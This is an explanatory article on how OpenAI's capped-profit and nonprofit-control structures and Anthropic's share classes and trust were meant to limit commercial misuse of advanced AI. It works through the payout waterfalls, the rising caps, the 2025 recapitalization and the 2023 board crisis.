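# Corporate structures and contracts meant to keep transformative AI from commercial misuse

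## What these constraints are meant to prevent, and the legal tools they use

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have adopted unusual corporate structures and contracts that limit what they can do for profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put a charity in charge of its commercial business and set ceilings on what investors could earn. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave a trust with no financial stake the power to elect most of its directors. The founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory, asked for safeguards when they sold it to Google. These efforts all respond to the worry that a company whose AI could do most paid work might earn more than any business before it. Its investors would press it to deploy the technology fast and keep the gains, and people outside the company would have little say in either.

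Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the extreme case when he said that OpenAI, if it succeeded, might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is the whole region that anything starting from here could ever reach. Altman said this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring.

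OpenAI's founders were thinking of Google in particular. In an email in May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory at the time. When Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI, they wrote that its aim was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015).

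AI developers turned to investors anyway, because the work costs more than donors will give. By 2019, Brockman and Sutskever expected OpenAI to need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had signed leases and other deals that commit it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion within twelve months, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). The company was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules.

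Whoever supplies money on that scale has leverage. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns, so even a company motivated mainly by safety would have to behave like a profit maximizer to stay at the frontier. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets that prediction beside remarks by people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky called the pressure real but did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under it.

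Kaplan's complaint, though, is about rivals, and no corporate structure can remove them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which every firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter the market. The model is theoretical, not a measurement of real laboratories. If it is roughly right, a company could shield its board completely from shareholders and still be pushed by competition to favor speed over safety.

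Turning investors away also has a drawback. In 2023, Altman recalled someone saying that too little would happen if OpenAI were a nonprofit and too much if it were a for-profit. Hedley and colleagues oppose the restructuring but do not claim that a commercial company could never build such AI responsibly. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to raise capital while limiting what investors get in return.

### Terms and dates

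Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, did much to popularize the term. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* compares the change to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on the AI's effects, nobody can apply it with much confidence until those effects occur.

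Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is more often defined by ability. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, lists other definitions based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10 percent growth in world output. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told a Senate committee that AGI is "a weakly defined term". A vague definition does little harm in a mission statement, but it can do a great deal in a contract that changes a partner's rights once AGI arrives, such as the one OpenAI signed with Microsoft.

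Commercial misuse here means using advanced AI to profit its owners in ways that compromise safety or broadly shared benefit. The term excludes misuse by customers, such as writing malware with a chatbot, which companies address through usage policies and monitoring. It also excludes profit alone, since OpenAI's 2019 structure promised investors a capped return. OpenAI's commitment in its Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power" comes close to naming the harm.

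Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" arm, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which exchanged the capped interests for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. This left the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) with 26 percent, Microsoft with 27 percent, and other investors and employees with 47 percent, according to Murray and Andhov's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the public offering raised about $93.5 billion, and a private sale of non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft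 and Nvidia, raised a further $26 billion.

### Decisions, money and use

A constraint on an AI company can limit who makes the decisions, who receives the money, or who may use the technology. OpenAI once claimed to have all three. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, told senators that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business. Legal commitments capped what investors and employees could earn, and the nonprofit kept the rest. AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", so Microsoft, which had put billions into the company, would have no automatic right to use them.

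None of these can substitute for another. A profit cap doesn't restrict releases, so a company could give every dollar above the cap to charity and still release a dangerous model. A trust that elects directors may produce a careful board without moving any money to the public. Hedley and colleagues separate the question of who gets the profits above the cap from the question of who would own AGI itself. They point out that a nonprofit owner could subsidize access to AGI or even transfer control of it to a government body. An investor-owned company would have no particular reason to do either, even if it shared its profits generously.

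The limits on money and use depend largely on the limit on decisions. The people who make a company's decisions can renegotiate the contracts that govern money and use, so a company that loses its limit on decisions may soon lose the others. Financial interests can also influence the people who decide. OpenAI's 2019 rules were meant to guard against this. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold financial stakes in OpenAI LP, and only directors without stakes could vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts.

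### Companies and charities

In an ordinary company, investors buy shares, which normally carry a vote and a claim on profits. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware entities, and Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

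Shareholders have no right to manage a company's daily operations, as the law textbook at Open Casebook stresses, so the shareholders of an AI company cannot order it to release a model. But they can usually replace the directors. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the voting shares may, with some exceptions, remove any director with or without cause. A chief executive who delays a profitable product therefore answers to a board whose members answer to people who may want the profit. To limit the company's decisions, a founder has to change this chain of accountability, and the obvious place to do so is the election of directors.

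A charity has no such chain because it has no shareholders. Its founding document sets out a public purpose. It may charge for services, pay salaries and own companies, but it may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to charitable ends. Nobody has a claim on its profits or on the proceeds if it were sold, and in that sense it has no owners. OpenAI's articles of incorporation state that its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and rule out "the private gain of any person".

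This makes a charity attractive as the holder of control over a company, but it also makes raising money harder, because a charity cannot sell a stake in itself. Hedley and colleagues count $130.5 million in donations to OpenAI during its years as a pure nonprofit, far short of the billions its leaders wanted. A charity also has no shareholders who can sue if they think its directors have betrayed them, and the public it exists to serve generally cannot sue either. Supervision falls to the state attorney general, who can go to court to protect the charity's purpose and assets.

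### Fiduciary duty

Directors of companies and charities are fiduciaries. Lumen Learning, an online textbook, defines a fiduciary as "a person to whom power is entrusted for another's benefit". *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes the two main parts of fiduciary duty in Delaware. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide.

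The "other" in that definition depends on the kind of organization. Directors of an ordinary company serve the corporation and its stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that Anthropic and OpenAI Group now have, must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Directors of a charity serve its purpose. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charitable foundation with a limited purpose "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Hedley and colleagues base much of their argument on that sentence. In their view, OpenAI's nonprofit could not sell its control at any price, because no sum of money would serve its particular purpose as well as control of a leading AI company.

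Courts give directors wide latitude in meeting these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that a majority of disinterested directors made with due care and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. This weakens the common claim that the law forces ordinary companies to maximize profit. A conventional board could hold back a risky model and defend the choice as good for stockholders in the long run. But the rule equally protects a board that decides to hurry. In most cases, the wording of the duty will therefore matter less than who chose the directors and who can remove them.

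### Share classes

A company can split the right to choose directors from the right to profits by issuing different classes of shares. The Delaware Code allows a certificate of incorporation to give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors. Only that class may then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes five classes:

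| Anthropic's stock | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| Class F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
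| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Buyers of Class A stock get a full share of any profits, but they have no part in choosing most of the board and cannot outvote the founders for the remaining seats. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. These arrangements limit decisions but do not cap what Class A and Class N holders may earn.

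### Charters and contracts

Rights like these are set out in the company's charter, which in Delaware is the certificate of incorporation filed with the state. (OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a public statement of principles, not a charter in this legal sense.) A charter binds the company, its directors and everyone who later buys its shares. Amending it ordinarily requires a proposal from the board and approval by holders of a majority of the voting shares. If the change would harm the special rights of a class of shares, that class usually votes separately too, which can give it a veto.

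A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and if they all agree, they can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Outsiders may never see the text. A contract therefore helps stop one party from backing out alone, but offers little protection once both want a new deal. In April 2025 Hedley and colleagues cited reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had discussed dropping the restriction on Microsoft's access to AGI. The public had no vote on whether the companies could do this, although the restriction existed largely for its benefit.

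A pledge is weaker still, because the company that made it can withdraw it alone. In 2019 OpenAI tried to give its pledge more weight by having investors and employees sign agreements that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Brockman and Sutskever's announcement for OpenAI also included the reservation that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The return caps were part of the same contracts, and OpenAI negotiated them with each investor separately. The nonprofit had the most to lose if the caps rose, but its board also controlled the company that needed the money.

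## Capped profit: limits on what investors can earn

OpenAI's 2019 contracts capped what investors and employees could earn and gave any returns above the cap to the nonprofit. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps later, as the work progressed and the risk fell.

An investor whose returns are capped could still lose everything. If the business did well, the investor would collect a share of the profits until the total reached the cap, and then nothing more. On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, for which the cap would take effect only after the investor had received $1 billion. The first round came to a little over $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), so those investors could together collect at most a little over $10 billion. The investors included the venture firm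 Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

OpenAI's 100-fold cap applied only to the first round of investment, though people often describe it as the company's only cap. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of that round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently referring to new investments. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects these statements, concludes that OpenAI was less a capped-profit company than one that "tends to negotiate profit caps with investors".

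### The order of payment

The cap limits how much an investor can receive in total, but it doesn't determine who gets paid first. That order matters to the nonprofit because whoever is paid last gets nothing if the money runs out before then.

The terms became public in January 2023, while Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Microsoft would take 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would get 49 percent, other investors 49 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent, with a different cap for each set of investors. Two days later Fortune (2023), citing documents, added that a group called "first close partners" would recover their capital before Microsoft received its 75 percent. The fullest account, Kahn's *The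 inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), reported that Microsoft would keep its 49 percent until it had made a profit of $92 billion, and that the other investors and employees would keep their 49 percent until they had earned about $150 billion. Those shares would then pass to the nonprofit.

Together, these reports give the following sequence. The amounts in the last column are calculated from the reported terms, assuming the caps stay fixed.

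| Stage | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Nonprofit | Profit paid out during the stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. First investors recover their capital | Waits | First investors paid | Waits | Their original investment |
| 2. Microsoft recovers $13 billion | 75% | Division of the other 25% not reported | Not reported | $17 billion |
| 3. Microsoft earns $92 billion in profit | 49% | 49% | 2% | $188 billion |
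| 4. The others reach $150 billion | Nothing | 49% | 51% | $118 billion |
| 5. Everything after that | Nothing | Nothing | 100% | No limit |

The fourth stage follows from the numbers, because Microsoft and the other investors would collect at the same rate but Microsoft would reach its lower ceiling first. On these terms OpenAI would have had to pay out about $323 billion, not counting the first investors' capital, before all further money went to the nonprofit. By then the nonprofit would have received about $64 billion, nearly all of it in the fourth stage.

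All three accounts give the 75 percent figure, and Semafor and Kahn both report the two 49 percent shares. Semafor reported separately, but Kahn co-wrote the earlier Fortune article, and both Fortune articles drew on documents that Fortune had seen. They differ slightly on the $150 billion. The first assigned it to venture capitalists buying employees' shares, while Kahn assigned it to venture investors and employees together. Only Semafor mentioned the nonprofit's 2 percent, though Kahn's two 49 percent shares leave exactly 2 percent. Fortune (2024) still described the 75 percent arrangement as current in August 2024, but it was repeating its own reporting from the year before.

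All of this was far off when the companies signed. OpenAI expected costs of about $544.5 million and revenue of less than $30 million in 2022, and it forecast $1 billion in revenue for 2024. Kahn wrote that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" for a period that depended on how quickly OpenAI could make money.

### Microsoft's $92 billion and the rising cap

The $92 billion figure came up again in May 2026, during the jury trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft in Oakland, California. Musk's lawyer questioned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had sent to the board in January 2023. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, the memo projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. Nadella confirmed the figures and added that the return could just as easily have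 been zero. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the sum a target.

Reports from the trial present $92 billion as what Microsoft hoped to earn, while the documents from 2023 gave it as the most Microsoft could earn. The simplest explanation is that Smith's memo showed the board what Microsoft would make if OpenAI did well enough for Microsoft to reach its cap. The ratio also fits what Altman had said in 2021, since $92 billion is about seven times $13 billion, or eight times if Microsoft also recovered its capital.

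A footnote in the memo mentioned an increase of 20 percent a year, starting in 2025. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* treats this as growth in the projected return. But The Information and The Economist had both reported in 2023 that the cap itself would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, and OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the forum post on the profit cap recorded it. If the footnote refers to the same term, Microsoft's cap in billions of dollars after *n* increases would be

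92 × 1.2ⁿ

The cap would rise to $110 billion after one increase, $132 billion after two, $159 billion after three and about $191 billion after four. So it would more than double by 2028 and reach about $570 billion after ten increases.

A cap that rises over time can be reasonable, because money received in fifteen years is worth less than money received now. A fixed cap therefore becomes stricter the longer investors wait. A company that expects to spend a decade on research before it makes a profit might have to let the cap grow somewhat to attract any investors. But growth of twenty percent a year is far more than is needed to offset inflation, and it can prevent the cap from ever taking effect.

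Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft had received $30 billion in profits in 2025 and 10 percent more each year after that. A fixed cap of $92 billion would have stopped the payments during the third year, when the total reached $99 billion. If the cap rose 20 percent a year, the total would never reach it. The total would come closest in the sixth year, at $231 billion against a cap of $275 billion. After that, the gap would keep widening because the cap would rise each year by more than Microsoft received.

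In general, payouts must reach a rising cap while they are still growing quickly, because once they grow more slowly than the cap, they fall further below it. An investor might still prefer no cap, since profits could surge early enough for payouts to reach it. But the public's claim would depend on such a surge, and steady commercial success, however large, might never send the residual to the nonprofit.

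### A residual compared with a flat share

In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the investors' caps for ordinary shares amounting to 26 percent of the new company. A simplified calculation shows when each arrangement would pay the nonprofit more.

Let V be everything the company ever pays to its owners, and C the sum of all the investors' caps. If investors collect everything until they reach their caps, the nonprofit receives

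max(0, V − C)

that is, V − C when payouts exceed the caps, and nothing otherwise. A flat share gives it 0.26 × V. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, which means V = C/0.74. Below that point the flat share pays more, and above it the residual does. With caps of $100 billion the two are equal at $135 billion of payouts, and with caps of $500 billion at $676 billion.

| Illustration | Sum of caps (C) | Total payouts (V) | Residual | Flat 26% share |
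| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low caps, very high payouts | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| High caps, very high payouts | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| High caps, lower payouts | $500 billion | $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |

Neither sum of caps is an official figure, but the higher one is plausible. The caps Kahn reported for Microsoft and the other investors add up to $242 billion, and four increases of 20 percent applied to all of them would bring the total to $502 billion. At payouts of $1 trillion, the flat share gives the nonprofit more than the capped arrangement once the caps exceed $740 billion. The $242 billion total would pass that mark with the seventh increase, in 2031, even if OpenAI took on no new investors.

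The two arrangements also differ in how much the nonprofit gains from each further dollar. Once investors reach their caps, the nonprofit receives the whole dollar under a residual claim, but only 26 cents under a flat share. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI completed the exchange, its board chair, Bret Taylor, argued that the company's success would make the nonprofit's shares more valuable. That is true, but the old structure would have given the nonprofit almost four times as much of each extra dollar in the outcomes OpenAI had designed it for.

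The calculation omits a lot, most of which favors the flat share. A shareholder can sell some shares, or collect a dividend, long before investors would have reached their caps. The flat share is also less risky. Suppose there are caps of $500 billion, a one-in-ten chance that payouts reach $5 trillion, and a nine-in-ten chance that they reach only $100 billion. The residual is then worth $450 billion on average and the flat share $153 billion, but the residual has a nine-in-ten chance of paying nothing. A charity that wants to fund anything in that case may sensibly accept the lower average.

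New shares reduce the foundation's percentage, but under the old design each new investor would have brought a new cap and increased C. The formula also leaves out the small share that Semafor reported for the nonprofit before the caps were reached, and the foundation's right to additional shares in some circumstances under the 2025 deal. It uses the same V for both arrangements. If removing the caps allowed OpenAI to raise more money and build a larger business, the foundation's 26 percent would apply to a larger total.

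### Whether the caps did their job

The argument for a cap is that it can reserve the most extreme gains for the public without making it much harder for a company to raise capital now. Semafor noted that venture investors might hope to make 20 or 30 times their money. Returns above 100 times their investment hardly affect their decision to invest, so they give up little by accepting a cap at that level. Those outcomes matter most to the public, because in them a single company captures a large part of the world economy. The Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies pledge part of any extreme profits in advance, relies on similar reasoning.

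But a limit that investors barely notice might also do very little. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, raised this doubt in an email in July 2019, days before the company announced its first investment in OpenAI. She wrote that because the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among the documents filed in Musk's lawsuit.

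Hood's remark fits 2019 better than later years. By October 2025, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, according to the Miami Herald (2026). That exceeds the $92 billion cap, even if the cap is raised once by 20 percent and the return of the original $13 billion is added. The comparison is imperfect, since the $135 billion was the price of shares that no longer had a cap. But it suggests that the limit had become expensive for Microsoft and that removing it transferred real value to the company. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion in early 2023 to $852 billion by the end of March 2026. Some of that increase is new money from investors, but the old caps, at single-digit multiples, would have mattered a great deal at such prices.

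Hood's second point in the same email has held up better. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make its money mainly from Azure, its cloud computing business, and the cap did not apply to that income. OpenAI would spend much of Microsoft's investment on Microsoft's own computers. In testimony reported by Quartz (2026), Michael Wetter, who works in corporate development at Microsoft, put Microsoft's revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion. Because this figure is revenue, not profit, it cannot be added directly to the return on the investment. But a partner that supplies computing or resells the product can earn money from the company without owning any of it. A cap on investment returns limits only part of what such a partner gains, so the partner still has largely the same interest in rapid growth.

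Caps might also drive investors away. In January 2023, Kahn reported that investors wanted far more employee shares than were on offer, despite the caps and Microsoft's place near the front of the line for profits. But in December 2024, OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and Fortune (2024) wrote that the unusual structure was making it harder to raise money. By May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in OpenAI's two most recent rounds had reportedly won the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if it did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. One of those rounds, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, depended on OpenAI completing its recapitalization by the end of 2025.

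It's hard to tell from this how much the caps themselves deterred investors. Investors also objected to the nonprofit's control, and anyone investing billions of dollars will ask for better terms if they might get them. The conditions also changed the choice facing OpenAI's board. By accepting money it might have to return, the company had agreed to terms under which keeping the old structure would cost it tens of billions of dollars.

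The most damaging weakness was that the parties could renegotiate, and OpenAI was often eager to please the other side. In February 2021, during talks over a new investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

Microsoft also had an effective veto over major changes. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and payments to its partners, that required approval from a majority of the investors, weighted by how much they had contributed. Microsoft had supplied 85 percent of the money. The people meant to benefit from the residual had no comparable right and relied on the nonprofit's board to refuse a bad bargain for them.

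### Why OpenAI removed the caps

OpenAI's leaders cited capital needs and competition as reasons to drop the profit cap. In 2019 they had estimated that building AGI would require around $10 billion. In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to all of humanity required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions (OpenAI, 2025). He called for "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" and wrote that the capped-profit design had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

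The argument about money has some force, because a cap set as a multiple grows with the amount invested. At seven times the investment, the cap is $70 billion on $10 billion of capital and $3.5 trillion on $500 billion. With a cap of $3.5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive almost nothing until OpenAI had become one of the most profitable companies in history. At that scale, a flat share may well serve a charity better. OpenAI could have set much lower multiples, but investors had little reason to accept them when they could buy ordinary shares in a rival.

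The argument about competition is weaker than it looks. If many companies build AGI, competition should push prices down, and no single company is likely to earn the enormous profits that the caps were meant to redirect. The caps would then rarely take effect and would cost investors little. They would cost investors a lot only if one company pulled far ahead, which is the situation OpenAI created them for. Competition mainly weakens OpenAI's bargaining position, since its rivals offer investors uncapped returns. That is a reason to drop the caps in order to raise money, but it has little bearing on whether the public still needed them.

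Both reasons also concern investors whom OpenAI still had to attract, so they don't explain why it would release those who had already accepted a cap and invested. Yet the October 2025 recapitalization removed the limits on Microsoft's returns entirely. A more likely explanation is that Microsoft could veto changes to OpenAI's structure and had a strong incentive to ask for something in exchange for its consent. Microsoft's separate share of OpenAI's revenue is still capped. The Information reported in May 2026 that, under terms the companies had recently amended, those payments would stop at $38 billion.

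A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2025) argued that OpenAI had retreated from its nonprofit mission in two steps, first by proposing a capped-profit company and then by lifting the cap. The column goes too far in treating the two steps as alike, because the 2019 structure, unlike the 2025 one, left the nonprofit with a claim on everything above the caps.

Lawyers at the trial disputed whether the nonprofit got a fair price for that claim. Musk's lawyers had hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert. On the facts that they asked him to assume, he said, the nonprofit had given up significant value in both the 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization without properly evaluating what it received in return. A lawyer for Microsoft replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission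 that it could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that it could have had more with a more careful board, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Whether the exchange was fair also depends on what the residual was worth when the board gave it up, and that depends mostly on how likely OpenAI was to earn the extraordinary profits that its founders had worried about.

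## Nonprofit control: OpenAI's board from 2019 to 2023

The nonprofit's directors had to protect its claim on future profits, and they also controlled the company that was supposed to earn them. OpenAI's founders had fought over that control in 2017, while planning a for-profit arm. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, own most of its equity and control most of its board seats. According to OpenAI's court papers from its dispute with Musk (OpenAI, 2025), Sutskever replied that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", so it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". Musk left in February 2018, and the remaining founders put the new business under the nonprofit's board.

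### How the charity ran the business

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which limited partners supply money and share the profits while a general partner makes the decisions. Investors and employees were limited partners, and the general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a company whose only member was the charity. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) pieced together this chain of control from tax filings and OpenAI's public descriptions. The dates below come from OpenAI's court papers.

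| Entity | Role | Who managed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Inc. (December 2015) | The charity | Its own board |
| OpenAI GP LLC | Manager of the commercial entities | OpenAI, Inc. |
| OpenAI LP (September 2018; OpenAI OpCo, LLC from January 2023) | Took the first investors' money and employed most of the staff | OpenAI GP LLC, as general partner |
| OpenAI Global, LLC (December 2022) | The company in which Microsoft had a minority interest | OpenAI GP LLC, as manager |

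By 2025, OpenAI also had a holding company that pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and other investors and owned most of OpenAI Global, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

The charity controlled these entities through its right to manage them and did not need to own most of them. Aprill and colleagues infer from a detail in the charity's tax return that it owned 50 percent or less of OpenAI LP. Investors could therefore supply most of the money without gaining a vote on who sat on the charity's board, although they had a say over major changes to the structure.

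Retaining control also helped the charity keep its tax exemption. In a 2003 case about a hospital charity, a federal appeals court wrote that when a nonprofit retains control of a partnership it enters, courts presume that the partnership's activities mainly serve the charitable purpose. OpenAI's partnership agreement also put the charitable purpose ahead of the other partners' profits. Any contract between the partnership and the charity had to give the charity market terms or better.

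OpenAI warned investors, in a purple box at the start of their paperwork, that the partnership "may never make a profit" and that the general partner could put all the cash flow back into research without owing them anything. The agreement for OpenAI Global advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

The limits on directors' financial stakes, and on voting by those who held them, were meant to keep a majority of the board independent of investors. In March 2019, OpenAI listed three employees on the board (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six, so at most two directors could hold stakes. Its members were the same three employees, Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer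 site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority could add or remove directors, and The Economist's *Non-profit motives* described the board as "answerable only to itself".

The smaller board had two weaknesses. The three outsiders could not outvote the three founders unless a founder joined them. The rules on financial stakes covered only directors, while the staff the directors relied on worked mostly for the commercial arm and held equity in it.

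### The dismissal and the return

On November 17, 2023, Altman joined a video call and Sutskever told him that he was fired. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) recounts the call from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. Sutskever and the three outsiders had voted for the dismissal. Brockman, the only other director, lost his seat too. In its public announcement, the board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave little further explanation.

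The dismissal came while employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at $80 billion to $90 billion. They had few earlier chances to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites press reports that investors began pulling out of the sale and considered marking the equity down to zero.

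By November 18, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella already had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house the people leaving OpenAI, according to documents shown at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. He testified that he didn't want them to start their own company or be recruited by other companies.

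The board had named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. When she tried to bring Altman back, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. By November 20, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Murati was the first to sign, although she had earlier brought complaints about Altman's management to the board. Sutskever also signed.

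The letter did not legally bind the directors. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and the three outsiders still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides, so they could have refused. On November 21, they agreed to Altman's return and to a new board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took another seat. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024 under pressure from antitrust regulators. The employees' share sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

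### Microsoft's part in choosing the directors

The trial showed how closely Altman and Microsoft had worked together on choosing the new board. Courthouse News reported that jurors saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible directors. In one thread, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a venture investor who had sat on Amazon's board for 14 years, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later became a director.

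Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that a for-profit corporation had in effect chosen the board of a nonprofit. According to GeekWire, Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, which the board could have ignored. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new members.

Both descriptions can be true. The old board kept its legal power to appoint directors, but it used that power while most of OpenAI's employees had an open job offer from Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, was commenting on the candidates. His objections to Greene and Gordon concerned Microsoft's competitive position, which has no obvious connection to a charity's mission. Nadella also testified that he proposed "mostly general business leaders" because "I didn't think the challenge was safety".

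### A breakdown of trust

Stokel-Walker notes that an outside review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode therefore tested the board's power to enforce a decision. It provides little evidence of how well the directors would have judged a case of commercial misuse because, as far as the public record shows, they were not deciding whether to block a profitable product or deal.

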